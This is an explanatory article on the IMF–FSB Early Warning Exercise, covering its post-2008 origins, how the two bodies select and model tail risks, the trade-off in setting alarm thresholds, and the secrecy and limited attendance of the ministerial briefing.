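# The IMF–FSB Early Warning Exercise and confidential warnings of systemic risk

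## What the exercise is and why it was created

The Early Warning Exercise (EWE) is a confidential briefing on unlikely but severe risks to the world economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) hold it twice a year for finance ministers and central bank governors, during the Spring and Annual Meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF's First Deputy Managing Director, its second-ranking official, presents one half, and the chair of the FSB's Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities (SCAV) presents the other. Both describe possible shocks and suggest what governments might do beforehand. Neither body publishes a report of the session, although Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, put attendance at some 80 people. Robinson wrote that study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), an internal evaluator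 that is independent of management.

### The institutions and the vocabulary

The Nation's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026) compares the IMF to a family doctor because it examines the economies of its 191 member countries every year, lends to those in crisis and trains their officials. The FSB brings together national financial authorities and the bodies that set international standards for banks, insurers and markets. Its decisions are not binding, as it notes in its work programme for the year (FSB, 2026). The G20, a forum of large economies, began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, according to openDemocracy's *The G20 and the post crisis world*. Its heads of government first met in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

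The audience for the exercise is the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and governors who advise the IMF. Each seat represents one country or a group of countries. The committee's role may go beyond advice, as *IMFC chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026) describes it as a group of finance ministers who set the IMF's direction. Some of the committee's work is public. After its April 2026 meeting, the IMF (2026) released a statement in which the committee's chair named the conflict in the Middle East as a major new global shock.

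Ministers do not arrive uninformed. Just before each IMFC meeting the IMF publishes its flagship reports: the World Economic Outlook, the Global Financial Stability Report and the Fiscal Monitor, which deals with government finances. These mostly cover fairly likely departures from the IMF's central forecast, which economists call the baseline. The exercise is for tail risks, events that are plausible but improbable and that would have severe consequences. (The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution.)

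Suppose a pension fund has put much of its money into private loans, which it cannot sell quickly, and also holds derivatives, contracts whose value moves with interest rates. If rates jump and the contracts lose value, the other parties to them demand cash at once, which is known as a margin call. To raise the cash, the fund sells whatever it can sell fast, probably government bonds. One fund in this position is a problem for its own pensioners, but if dozens of funds hold similar positions, they all sell the same bonds in the same week, which pushes the price down further and leads to more margin calls.

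The jump in rates is the trigger. The vulnerability is the combination of similar positions and too little cash, which can exist for years without causing harm. The tail risk is the whole sequence, ending in a bond market that stops working. In October 2026, Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets* quoted two IMF economists, Athanasios Vamvakidis and Jason Wu, on a very similar danger among pension funds and insurers. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, an article by 耿 and 刘 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua about the same Global Financial Stability Report, gives the general rule that a shock may not threaten stability by itself but can become systemic if weaknesses in the markets amplify it.

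### What went wrong before 2008

Before the crisis, the IMF looked for global risks mainly in the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report, and for national ones in its yearly country reviews, known as Article IV consultations. Two internal exercises supported this work, one on emerging markets and one on exchange rates and external imbalances. According to Robinson, IMF staff did little real assessment of vulnerabilities in advanced countries because they implicitly believed that a crisis there was very unlikely. They also did little work on how trouble in a large economy might spread to others, and nobody was responsible for combining the separate risks into one global picture. Robinson adds that the IMF's culture made these gaps worse, because departments kept to themselves, staff tended toward groupthink, and too few of them understood how the financial system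 and the wider economy affect each other.

Towe (2024) writes in *The IMF and Its Mandate* that the IMF had run a program with the World Bank since 1999 to examine the soundness of countries' financial systems. Participation was voluntary, and the program concentrated on emerging and developing economies, but the crisis started in the United States. In 2010 the IMF made periodic stability assessments mandatory for 25 members with systemically important financial sectors.

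Even when the staff did write about risk, they often did it badly, leaving ministers with little they could use. An IMF review in 2008 found a "satisfactory" discussion of risks to the baseline in only about 36 percent of country reports. The reviewers complained that reports listed many risks without ranking them, hedged too much, tended to pick the most obvious risks, and missed crucial external ones.

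John Lipsky, who presented the exercise for the IMF in its early years as First Deputy Managing Director, said in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) that there had been danger signs, but analysts had failed to "connect the dots" and give policymakers a warning they could act on. This diagnosis is somewhat kinder than Robinson's, since it assumes that the danger signs had already been identified. The IMF had identified hardly any across much of the advanced world. In the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (The White House, 2008), the G20 leaders conceded that policymakers, regulators and supervisors in some advanced countries had not adequately appreciated or addressed the risks building up in financial markets.

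A briefing on tail risks remedies some of these failures better than others, so it matters which account is right. It suits Lipsky's problem well, because when people from several departments and two institutions work on one presentation, somebody should notice how the risks are connected. It does less about a blind spot, because staff who think advanced economies are safe will choose tail risks accordingly. It helps with negligent regulators only if those who attend the briefing act on it afterward.

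The IMF already had a private channel for warnings in 2007, so a lack of secrecy was not the problem either. Robinson records that before the crisis, department heads gave the IMF's Executive Board, the directors who represent member countries at its headquarters, confidential updates that included emerging risks. Those updates differed in an important way because they went to directors and not to ministers, but the IMF still did not use this channel to deliver the warning that mattered.

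### From the G20's request to the first session

The G20 asked for the exercise, but the IMF and the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's smaller predecessor, had already more or less volunteered. On November 6, 2008, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's Managing Director, wrote to the G20 leaders, who were about to meet in Washington. According to IMF (2015), he listed a reliable early warning and response system among the longer-term tasks. A week later, he and Mario Draghi, the Forum's chair, announced in a joint letter to ministers and governors that the two bodies would cooperate in "conducting early warning exercises" (Strauss-Kahn and Draghi, 2008).

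The leaders met two days later and agreed that the IMF, together with an enlarged Forum and other bodies, should get better at identifying vulnerabilities and anticipating stresses. According to Lipsky, G20 finance ministers gave the IMF and the Forum the task in late 2008 and wanted the exercise ready by the IMF's Annual Meetings in Istanbul in 2009.

The leaders renewed the request at their London summit on April 2, 2009. Their statement in G20's *London Summit* (2009) established the FSB as the Forum's successor, with a stronger mandate and every G20 country as a member. A longer declaration, preserved in "The World and Japan" Database (2009), spelled out the duty.

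The FSB's mandate included working with the IMF on Early Warning Exercises and reporting to the IMFC and the G20's ministers and governors on both the build-up of risks and "the actions needed to address them." The clause, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, does not require secrecy.

The first session, a dry run, followed almost immediately at the IMFC's spring 2009 meeting. On September 1, ahead of the Istanbul meeting, the IMF's Executive Directors received an informal technical briefing on the exercise's methods.

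The IMF's factsheet *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) gives 2008 as the year the exercise was created, while Robinson writes that it was "set up in 2009." The dates differ because the G20 requested the exercise in 2008, but the FSB did not exist until April 2009, and nobody presented anything to ministers before that spring.

### Three aims and one disclaimer

Robinson, drawing on that September 2009 briefing, lists three aims for the exercise. The IMF and the FSB are to identify systemic vulnerabilities early enough for governments to correct them. When there are signs that a tail risk is about to materialize, they are to warn of it and suggest ways to limit the damage. They are also to rank policy recommendations and draw up contingency plans according to how likely each event is and how much harm it would do.

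Lipsky said the warnings should be "precise and compelling," describe serious but plausible scenarios, set out the consequences of doing nothing, and end with specific advice. He seems to have been responding to the 2008 reviewers' complaint about hedged lists.

With the aims comes a disclaimer that the IMF has repeated for more than a decade: the exercise does not predict crises. Lipsky said in 2010 that it does not try to predict their timing, and the IMF's factsheet goes a little further and disclaims predicting them at all. The reasoning follows from the pension fund example. An analyst with good data can find out that many funds hold the same positions and are short of cash. Nobody can say with any confidence which week rates will jump, or whether something else will set off the selling first. (The factsheet muddies this by speaking of vulnerabilities that could "trigger" crises. Lipsky's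 phrase, vulnerabilities that "predispose a system to a crisis," is the better one.)

The disclaimer fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits the second aim, because calling a risk imminent implies something about timing, however loosely. Ranking risks by probability also requires some forecasting. Perhaps the fairest reading is that the IMF and the FSB will say that danger is high or rising but won't name a date. That is sensible for a forecaster, but it makes the warnings harder to judge right or wrong afterwards, because a vulnerability may have been real even if nothing triggered a crisis.

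### Who covers what

The joint letter of November 2008 set out the first official division of labor between the IMF and the Forum. The IMF was responsible for surveillance of the global financial system, and the Forum's main job was to develop and coordinate regulatory and supervisory policy. For early warning, the IMF would assess systemic vulnerabilities and macro-financial risks, which arise from interactions between finance and the wider economy. The Forum would use its members' analyses to assess vulnerabilities within the financial system. National authorities, who answer to their own legislatures, remained responsible for carrying out policy. Strauss-Kahn and Draghi also allowed for joint reports "where appropriate."

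The IMF describes much the same split today, but adds a difference in time horizon. It tends to lead on economic, macro-financial and sovereign risks over the medium to longer term, and the FSB on regulatory and supervisory issues in the nearer term. In the pension fund case, the IMF might ask whether heavy government borrowing could push interest rates up sharply, while the FSB might ask whether the funds hold enough cash to meet margin calls. The weakness of this arrangement is that the danger comes from rates rising sharply while the funds are short of cash, so someone has to combine the two analyses.

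Towe describes the same division but says the presentations go to the G20, while Robinson and Lipsky say they go to the IMFC. The London declaration named both audiences, and Robinson says G20 representatives attend the IMFC session, so the difference is probably just shorthand.

### Still running, still closed

The exercise has continued beyond the crisis that led to its creation. The IMF's factsheet, dated January 2023, still described it as a semiannual assessment, and in February 2026 the FSB listed the Early Warning Exercises among the work it would continue that year. The most recent IMFC meeting took place in Bangkok on October 17, 2026. The Business Times' *Global economy resilient but ‘no room for complacency’, IMF committee head says* reports an agreed chair's statement, a press conference, and a walkout by nearly half the delegates during the Russian finance minister's remarks.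 For the closed side of the meeting, outsiders have only the FSB's plan for the year and no account of what ministers heard.

It is hard to guess what ministers might have heard in the closed session, because the IMF already issues alarming warnings in public. That month's Global Financial Stability Report warned of a bust in AI investments, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Mint reported that IMF economists had reviewed more than a dozen AI deals involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and had described how stress at key companies could spread through the circular financing between AI firms. A closed session is worth adding only if it gives ministers something the flagship reports can't.

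Lipsky said in 2010 that confidentiality makes for a candid exchange of views and keeps people from confusing a tail risk with the IMF's forecast. Candor here means being willing to state an unwelcome risk plainly and name who is exposed, which a finance minister would understandably do more freely in private. But confidentiality also reduces accountability, because legislatures, investors and the public can't find out what the IMF and the FSB warned of, whether they were right, or what the ministers did about it. How much more candid does secrecy make the discussion, and is that worth the loss of accountability?

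## Choosing and analyzing the risks

The IMF and the FSB prepare their halves of the exercise separately and in different ways. A small group of IMF staff picks the risks and answers to one senior official, while national authorities supply most of the FSB's data and can object to the result. Outsiders know about both processes mainly from two IEO studies and a policy brief that draws on anonymous interviews, so the details are most reliable for about 2012 to 2018. Both bodies may have changed their procedures since.

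### A small team in Washington

The IMF's management appoints a senior staff member to run the exercise and chair an Early Warning Group. Brooks, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective*, put the group at about eight staff from the departments for strategy, capital markets, fiscal affairs and research. Robinson also lists the area departments, which deal with particular regions and countries.

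The group starts by brainstorming. Its members look at the IMF's data, think of things that could go wrong in the global financial system, and then take their ideas to academics, central bankers, hedge fund managers and economists at large financial institutions. Staff also visit the main financial centers, and the IMF's chief economist hosts a conference call with leading academics. Lipsky defended such broad consultation as a way to avoid "fighting the last war." That makes sense, since a fund manager may notice a crowded trade well before it shows up in official statistics. (Fund managers also have money riding on which risks other people worry about, so the staff have to treat their tips with some care.)

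Brooks and colleagues thought these consultations were too informal and limited, and wanted a regular system that gave emerging markets a fairer say. They have a point, because staff who mostly visit large financial centers will mostly hear the concerns of people there.

Once the group has a shortlist, its members present their ideas to the head of the strategy department and then to the First Deputy Managing Director. The list goes through a few rounds of bargaining before it is final. The First Deputy Managing Director has a strong say because he or she will have to defend the choice in front of the ministers.

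The draft then skips the review by other departments that almost everything else at the IMF goes through before release. Zettelmeyer (2018), in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, the second of the IEO studies, describes how the teams behind the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report comment extensively on each other's drafts, and how the stability report typically goes through many rounds of revision. Each round lets a department correct mistakes, but also lets it soften statements about countries it will soon have to deal with. Zettelmeyer describes the early warning team as an ad hoc team whose leader works outside the usual hierarchy and reports directly to the First Deputy Managing Director, and he credits this freedom for much of what makes the presentations curious and stimulating.

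The exemption is partial, because management and the department heads still see the draft. But fewer people check it than would check a published chapter, and they may not have long. Robinson found that the team often makes key choices about content quite late, partly to keep the presentation current. Executive Directors hear an oral briefing about a week before the meeting, and they complained to him that the content could still change afterward. A late change of topic presumably also leaves little time for new modeling, so the team has to work with whatever analysis the IMF already has.

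Robinson found that the team favored risks close to the tail and left out the most extreme ones, which it thought unlikely to produce a useful discussion. Those go to a separate Tail Risk Group, which the IMF set up in spring 2013. Its members are relatively junior staff who do no other risk work, and they write a report before each of the two yearly meetings. The report goes to an internal committee on risk and then to management, but there is no obvious route for its ideas to reach ministers. Robinson worried that policymakers would lose sight of the most extreme risks.

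### The FSB's members and their data

The FSB's secretariat in Basel starts the process by compiling a list of vulnerabilities from its own year-round work, market intelligence and the financial stability reports that member authorities write about their own countries. It sends the list to the Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities, a subcommittee of the SCAV. The group collects most of its data directly from the member authorities and judges how likely each problem is and how much damage it could do. It then reports to the SCAV, whose members may suggest other topics or different ways of looking at those already on the list.

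The FSB's plenary, its main decision-making body, is also involved. Robinson says it discusses an outline, while Brooks and colleagues say it approves the final list. The IMF has a seat on the plenary, so it learns early what the FSB's half of the exercise will contain. The secretariat then prepares a short set of slides for the SCAV's chair. According to Zettelmeyer, the slides circulate to the whole SCAV before the chair presents them, on a no-objection basis, which means they go ahead unless someone objects.

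This arrangement gives the exercise access to better information. In the pension fund example, IMF staff could estimate from public sources that funds hold similar positions and are short of cash. The national supervisor might know which funds, and how much cash each one has. But the warning would embarrass the supervisor with the best data, and the no-objection procedure lets that supervisor object before the slide reaches other countries' ministers.

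The two bodies choose different topics. According to Robinson, the FSB's presentations leaned toward risks to the baseline, especially those connected with financial reforms its members had not finished, because the members saw these as most urgent. The IMF's team, which has no reform agenda to defend, covered a wider range of topics. Zettelmeyer reviewed the storyboards for the presentations from 2013 onward and found that until April 2016 the IMF's topics usually overlapped with those in its flagship reports. From October 2016 to April 2018 they dealt with politics, technology, fragmentation and declining trust. The FSB's material stayed much closer to the opening chapter of the Global Financial Stability Report.

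Zettelmeyer thought the IMF's shift might well be right for the times, but he thought it also meant that ministers were hearing less from the IMF in private about ordinary financial risks, the kind that start with too much debt in the wrong place. The published reports can discuss these risks only in terms that are safe to publish. He suggested an additional confidential meeting on them, perhaps for the ministers' deputies. A committee of regulators will tend to repeat what it is already working on, while a staff team free to choose its topics can drift away from its institution's main expertise.

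### What the models contribute

In its methodology paper for the exercise, the IMF (2010) describes a mixture of analytical techniques, databases, practical experience and "seasoned judgment," and rejects reliance on any single crisis model. IMF staff economists (2009) had argued for a similar approach, in which analysts first define what they mean by a crisis and then combine formal methods with consultation and judgment. The definition matters because crises in advanced economies are more likely to center on the financial sector than on a country's dealings with the rest of the world.

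Much of the quantitative material comes from the Vulnerability Exercise, in which IMF staff rate individual countries. They began with emerging markets in 2001 and added advanced economies in 2009 and low-income countries in 2011. (The names are confusing. Ahuja, Syed and Wiseman (2017), in *Assessing Country Risk*, mention that the IMF called this country-rating apparatus the Early Warning Exercise until 2010, when it made the ministers' briefing a separate product.)

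For emerging markets, which numbered 49 when Robinson wrote, staff compare 28 variables with fixed thresholds. A country with a current account deficit above 2.5 percent of GDP, for instance, scores 1 on that variable, and 0 otherwise. Staff add up the scores, giving more weight to the variables that have best distinguished crises from calm periods. The thresholds come from earlier crises in which foreign money suddenly stopped arriving, so a country could have a low score and still be heading for a different kind of crisis.

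For the 33 advanced economies, staff run a separate set of models for each sector, and each model produces a red, orange or green flag. Staff average the flags for external vulnerability but use the worst one for house prices, so a single red flag there counts even if the other models produce green ones. They rate a country as highly vulnerable if its number of flags is at least one standard deviation above the average across countries.

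Robinson points out that this makes the rating relative. If every advanced economy picks up two more flags in the same year, the average also rises by two, so no country's rating changes even though all of them have become more fragile. This is an awkward flaw in a system that the IMF built after a crisis across much of the rich world, and anyone using the ratings to look for a global tail risk would have to correct for it.

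Staff also estimate the probability of a crisis directly, with models that they built for advanced economies in 2009 and extended to emerging markets in 2013. Basu, Chamon and Crowe (2017), in *A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises*, define the events in the title as follows:

- A growth crisis is a drop in growth, compared with the average of the previous five years, that ranks among the worst 5 percent.
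- A fiscal crisis is a sudden tightening, in which a government with a deficit of at least 2.5 percent of GDP improves its balance by at least 2.5 percent of GDP in one year.
- A financial crisis is either a systemic banking crisis or a currency crash, which means a fall of at least 30 percent against the dollar that is also at least 10 points steeper than the previous year's.

For each indicator, such as credit growth, staff use past data from many countries to find the threshold that best separated the years just before a crisis from all other years. A country on the riskier side of the threshold gets a flag. Staff weight the flags by how well each indicator has performed, add them up to get a score, and then estimate the probability of a crisis from how often crises followed similar scores in the past.

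### Where to set the alarm

The warnings depend on where analysts set the thresholds, and no threshold avoids both missed crises and false alarms. In an invented sample of 200 country-years, 10 of which come just before a crisis, analysts using a loose threshold catch 8 of the 10 but raise 57 false alarms. A strict threshold reduces the false alarms to 19, but they then catch only 5 of the 10.

| Illustration with invented figures | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
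|---|---|---|
| Crises caught, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Missed-crisis rate | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| False alarms, of 190 quiet country-years | 57 | 19 |
| False-alarm rate | 57 ÷ 190 = 30% | 19 ÷ 190 = 10% |
| Sum of the two error rates | 50% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8 ÷ 65 = 12% | 5 ÷ 24 = 21% |

Even with the strict threshold, about four alarms in five are false. Crises are so rare that a modest error rate among the 190 quiet years produces far more false alarms than there are crises. The phrase "false-alarm rate" can also mislead. Basu and colleagues divide the false alarms by the number of quiet years, which gives 30 percent for the loose threshold. A finance minister would more naturally ask what share of the warnings were false, which is 88 percent at the same threshold.

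Basu and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest sum of the two error rates, so they would pick the loose one here. They acknowledge that this involves a value judgment. When crises make up 5 percent of the sample, their formula gives one missed crisis the same weight as 19 false alarms. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches three more crises and adds 38 false alarms, or nearly 13 for each extra crisis caught, which is fewer than 19. A government that would accept at most ten false alarms to avoid one missed crisis should prefer the strict threshold.

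The weight given to a missed crisis relative to a false alarm also changes with the sample. In advanced economies, crises occurred in only about 3 percent of country-years between 1985 and 2007, so the same formula treats one miss as being as bad as roughly 32 false alarms, a ratio that nobody seems to have chosen deliberately.

Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, made the political version of this argument on the fringes of the 2009 Istanbul meetings. According to GlobalCapital's *early warnings will focus politicians minds officials hope*, he said leaders could intervene too early and jeopardize growth, or wait and risk letting a bubble grow too big. He called this a "social choice" rather than a technical one, though economists have already made part of it in the IMF's models.

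With the thresholds in place, the models' two error rates add up to 0.30 on average for advanced economies between 1985 and 2007, the period from which staff estimated the models. A useless model would score 1. The financial crisis model scored 0.96 for 2008 to 2010, so it was almost worthless for the crisis that had prompted the work, even though its designers already knew what had happened and had picked their indicators with it in mind. Basu and colleagues don't consider those years a proper test, partly because the global crisis was so unusual. They suspect that the model lacked information on how banks in each country were connected to troubled banks in the United States.

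### Connections and judgment

That suspicion echoes Lipsky's complaint that nobody had connected the dots. To address this, IMF staff have added Bank for International Settlements data on cross-border bank lending to the Vulnerability Exercise. From 2011 they also wrote spillover reports on how China, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States affect other economies. Before writing each report, they asked officials in those five economies and in some emerging markets what worried them about the others' policies.

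Since 2012 an internal committee has also kept a quarterly list of global risks and judged how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The September 2013 list rated two of its twelve risks as high likelihood, including turbulence in emerging markets as the United States withdrew monetary stimulus, and five as low likelihood, including an oil shock from a geopolitical event. Staff use selected risks from the list in simulations to see which countries would suffer. This work is useful to the early warning team because a country's rating may show where the system is weak, but someone still has to think of a shock and trace how it would spread.

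The country ratings also depend on judgment. The economists who follow a country, known as its desk, compare the model's rating with their own, discuss the differences and set the final rating. Until 2013, models alone determined the overall ratings for advanced economies. Ahuja and colleagues call the combination of models and judgment a critical strength of the approach, because the desks know things about their countries that no formula includes.

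They are probably right, but the IMF's history gives some reason for unease. Before 2008, the staff relied on judgment, not a formula, when they ruled out a crisis in the advanced economies. Country desks can now overrule the models, and a desk may do so because it is fond of its country or tired of arguing with its finance ministry. The only figures on this are mildly reassuring. In the summer of 2013, desks agreed with the models on two-thirds of 145 countries, and where they disagreed, they raised the rating as often as they lowered it. If the desks had been protecting their countries, most of the changes should have gone in one direction.

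Zakharova, Maliszewski and colleagues set out newer methods for the Vulnerability Exercise in *How To Assess Country Risk With Machine Learning Models*. According to the IMF's summary, these methods can better capture interactions between parts of the economy and relationships that are hard to measure in normal times, and staff tested them against the conventional models. They should help detect the kinds of connections that were missed in 2008, but the IMF will still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one crisis.

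### Tail risks or impending ones?

By 2013 participants still disagreed about what sort of risk the exercise should look for. Some wanted it to cover only tail risks, as Lipsky had said it should, and others wanted it to cover impending risks, which are more likely and more immediate. Still others told Brooks and colleagues that its real purpose was the more modest one of getting national officials to talk to each other in a structured way.

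Brooks and colleagues defined impending risks as those one to two standard deviations from the most likely outcome, and tail risks as those three or more away. On a standard bell curve, an outcome at least one standard deviation from the average occurs about 32 percent of the time, at least two about 5 percent, and at least three about 0.3 percent. The definitions leave out risks between two and three standard deviations away, which probably include many of the more interesting ones. They also rely on being able to place a trade war or a debt crisis on a bell curve. Some participants conceded that such probabilities were hard to explain to policymakers.

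The exercise's stated aims include both finding vulnerabilities early and warning of risks that are about to materialize, so they don't settle whether to focus on tail risks or on risks closer to the baseline. In practice, the IMF stayed near the tail and the FSB near the baseline. Basu and colleagues argue that if ministers repeatedly hear that a crisis is imminent and none arrives, they may develop "signal fatigue" and stop listening while the underlying weakness remains. This argument favors focusing on tail risks, as long as they are presented as weaknesses to repair rather than events to expect. But a minister with little time may reasonably want to spend it on whatever is likely to go wrong this year.

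### One exercise, two presentations

For a few years the two bodies at least shared a list. The Early Warning List set out the key risks on which the IMF and the FSB agreed, and the IMF's Executive Board received it before the presentations. They dropped it in 2012. Robinson gives two reasons, which are that it took a great deal of work and that the final presentations did not always have much to do with it. The second reason is the more telling. If the late changes of topic had already made the joint list a poor guide to what ministers would hear, then giving it up lost less than it seems, but it also removed the one document on which both institutions had to agree. (Brooks and colleagues, writing in April 2013, still describe an Early Warning List, though they mean a separate one for each institution. They may have been using the old name for the shortlists that each side went on making.)

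Their brief sharply criticized coordination between the IMF and the FSB in general. When they asked an IMF staff member how much took place, the reply was "zero would not be a bad approximation." IMF staff told them that the IMF did most of the work, and some thought it could manage without the FSB. The FSB had no more than 40 full-time staff, while the IMF had 400 in its capital markets department alone. The brief called for steps to limit the "animosity" that seemed to have developed between the two, and proposed an FSB liaison office in Washington.

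This is fairly thin evidence for a quarrel. The brief cites interviews with Canadian officials, a former IMFC member and IMF staff, but none with anyone at the FSB. It also reports that some of those involved praised the coordination, that the two bodies' findings seldom contradicted each other outright, and that policymakers often found the differences helpful. Soon afterward, a member of the FSB's secretariat denied the charge, according to Central Banking's *FSB and IMF 'animosity' claim rejected*. An interested party's denial doesn't prove much either, but the academics themselves used milder language in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (Momani, Brooks and colleagues, 2013), where they argued only that the two bodies had not fully realized the advantages of working jointly.

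The IEO's studies support that milder version. In 2014 Robinson found the two presentations consistent but not integrated, and thought the collaboration had become less intense over time. In 2018 Zettelmeyer found that they were still not integrated, although both teams described their relationship as collegial and went through several rounds of coordination for each exercise. He attributed this to the growing gap between their topics and to their different procedures. If he is right, a liaison office would not have helped much, because the teams would still have been covering different topics under different procedures.

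Zettelmeyer suggested that the teams might brainstorm together, or even give one presentation in which the First Deputy Managing Director and the SCAV's chair took turns. He thought this would work only if the FSB gave its team the same latitude that the IMF's team has, and he wasn't sure that the FSB's governance would allow it. Integration might instead mean that the IMF's team had to clear its ideas with two dozen authorities, and he didn't think integration was worth that.

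## Delivering the warning in a closed meeting

Executive Directors hear the warning at an oral briefing about a week before their ministers do. The session is restricted and nobody hands out documents, and many directors told Robinson they found it hard to absorb without seeing the presentation. Since the IMF and the FSB dropped their joint list of risks, directors preparing their ministers have had to relay a spoken summary of a talk whose topic may still change.

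The IMF writes in its factsheet that "discussions at the IMF Executive Board" come before the presentation to senior officials. This makes the directors sound more influential than they probably are. In Robinson's account, the directors hear what the ministers will hear, and he doesn't mention any vote or approval.

The ministers' session is usually on the afternoon of the first day of the meetings. According to Brooks and colleagues, the IMF and the FSB each speak for 15 minutes. Ministers therefore have half an hour to absorb several months of work on complicated risks, and they receive nothing on paper to take home. Brooks and colleagues doubted that everyone in the audience could follow so much so quickly, especially those without a background in finance or macroeconomics.

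### Who gets a seat

In its later evaluation of the IMF's financial surveillance, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes an audience of about 50 governors and ministers, while Robinson counted some 80 people in the room. Both figures can be right, because each IMFC chair may bring two people, which gave the 24 chairs of that period 48 seats. The other 30 or so people were the IMF's management, some of its department heads, FSB staff, IMFC observers, G20 representatives and a few special guests.

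The number of seats has probably risen slightly since then. In November 2024, sub-Saharan African countries began sharing three constituencies instead of two, according to Business Today's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. The IMFC's chairs match those of the Executive Board, so if the rule of two people per chair still applies, there would now be 50 seats.

The Independent Evaluation Office also found that less than one-third of member countries had direct access to the presentations. The IMF had about 190 members at the time, so even if all 48 seats had gone to different countries, only about a quarter of the members would have had one. The real share must have been lower, because a country with a chair to itself, such as the United States, can fill both seats. (G20 representatives and guests may have brought in a few more countries, which would explain why the Office chose a looser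 figure.)

The countries left out are mostly small or poor. The 45 members in sub-Saharan Africa had four seats between them under the old arrangement and would have six now. Some of the people Robinson interviewed thought the exercise interested advanced and emerging economies more than low-income ones. The choice of topics may partly explain this, but ministers also have little reason to take an interest in a meeting they can't attend.

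Europe has a similar problem. The Netherlands and Belgium lead a constituency of 16 countries, including Luxembourg, Israel, Armenia and Ukraine (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The two leaders represent the group at the IMFC in alternate years, and the Netherlands does so in 2026, according to a paper from the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer. With two seats for the group, at least 14 of the 16 countries are not in the meeting. Ukraine has more reason than most to think about severe shocks, but it would normally depend on a Dutch or Belgian official to pass on what was said, and those who attend don't always pass it on.

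### The secrecy rules

Robinson's study sets out the rules as they stood in early 2014:

- Each IMFC chair may send no more than two people.
- The organizers circulate no papers in advance, except to designated lead speakers.
- Nobody takes formal minutes.
- Nobody formally sums up at the end.
- The IMF and the FSB give no report of the discussion to the public or to the Executive Board.

Robinson says the lack of papers is meant to encourage free, unscripted discussion. Lead speakers are presumably exempt because somebody has to start, but this allows their opening remarks to be as scripted as in any other meeting. There is no summing-up because the organizers want to influence how ministers think and don't need them to agree on anything.

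Under the rule about the Executive Board, Executive Directors hear only what the IMF and the FSB intend to tell ministers and get no official account of how the ministers replied, even though the directors oversee the IMF's daily business. A director may still learn about the replies informally from his or her own minister, if that minister attended.

The IMF keeps a record of its side of the exchange in the storyboards that the IEO studied in 2018. But nobody seems to have kept a comparable record of how ministers responded, such as who disputed a warning or promised to look into it. An evaluator can therefore assess the warnings much more easily than the response.

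After the meeting, the FSB sends its slides to its members, while the IMF keeps its own confidential. The FSB's slides reveal little new to its members, who helped prepare them. The IMF's team doesn't clear its slides with governments, so a leaked slide could embarrass a country that had no chance to object.

The difference also favors countries that are already well informed. The FSB's members are mostly large economies such as France, where an official at the finance ministry can read half of the exercise a few days later. An official in Moldova, which belongs to the Dutch-Belgian constituency but not to the FSB, has no right to read either half.

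### What happens in the room

Almost all the national officials and Executive Directors whom Robinson interviewed stressed that their ministers and governors were very keen to attend. Most thought the early warnings were less valuable than the chance to discuss the risks with colleagues and hear other views. The Independent Evaluation Office later surveyed the directors' offices, and more than 90 percent of those with an opinion said their authorities found the presentation useful. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it leaves out respondents without a view and relies on staff in Washington to report what their ministers think.

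Officials told the Office that the IMF's half was thought-provoking and led to lively discussion. The FSB's half seemed to prompt less discussion, partly because SCAV members had reviewed the material beforehand and many people in the audience already knew it. The FSB's careful procedure gives everyone a chance to object to the slides, but it also makes them less surprising when they are presented.

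Policymakers may not speak candidly even in a closed meeting, since eighty people is a fairly large audience for admitting that their banks are in trouble. Robinson also heard that senior policymakers were not always comfortable discussing risks in this setting, and that some participants could be quite defensive.

Brooks and colleagues write that the IMF's presentations gave countries a traffic light color: green for no problems, amber for caution, and red for trouble. Ministers whose countries got a red light could find this embarrassing and become defensive. If the pension funds from the earlier example were mostly in one country, its finance minister would see the red light appear on the screen while sitting next to colleagues whose central banks might hold that country's bonds.

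It is hard to know how much weight to give this story. The brief relies on anonymous interviews from late 2012 and early 2013, and it doesn't cite a particular one for the colors. Robinson reviewed several recent presentations and doesn't mention colors in them. He does describe red, orange and green flags in the Vulnerability Exercise, but those go only to the IMF's management and staff, and Brooks and colleagues themselves write that the country results of that exercise were for internal use. Perhaps the IMF showed ministers colors for a few sessions and then stopped, or perhaps someone confused the two exercises, which have similar names and share much of their data.

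The two accounts also differ on whether ministers discuss the warnings during the session. Robinson treats a stimulating discussion as a key objective and mentions lead speakers who open it. Brooks and colleagues write that the committee had no formal opportunity to discuss the presentations, and that the real conversation took place at a breakfast the next morning. Only the IMFC's "heavyweights" attended, nobody read from notes, and people interrupted each other. Past attendees considered the breakfast "just as, if not more, important" than the main meeting.

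Robinson is the better source on the main session, since he worked for the IMF's own evaluator and spoke to management, staff, directors and national officials. The format may have changed between the two studies, or the earlier interviewees may only have meant that the agenda set aside no time for debate. Brooks and colleagues' account of the breakfast relies on two unnamed people, a former IMFC member and an IMF staff member, and nobody else seems to have confirmed it publicly. It is still quite plausible, because ministers who are guarded in front of 80 people may well speak more freely with a few of their peers. If it is true, most of the countries at the main session missed the most useful conversation.

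### What outsiders can find out

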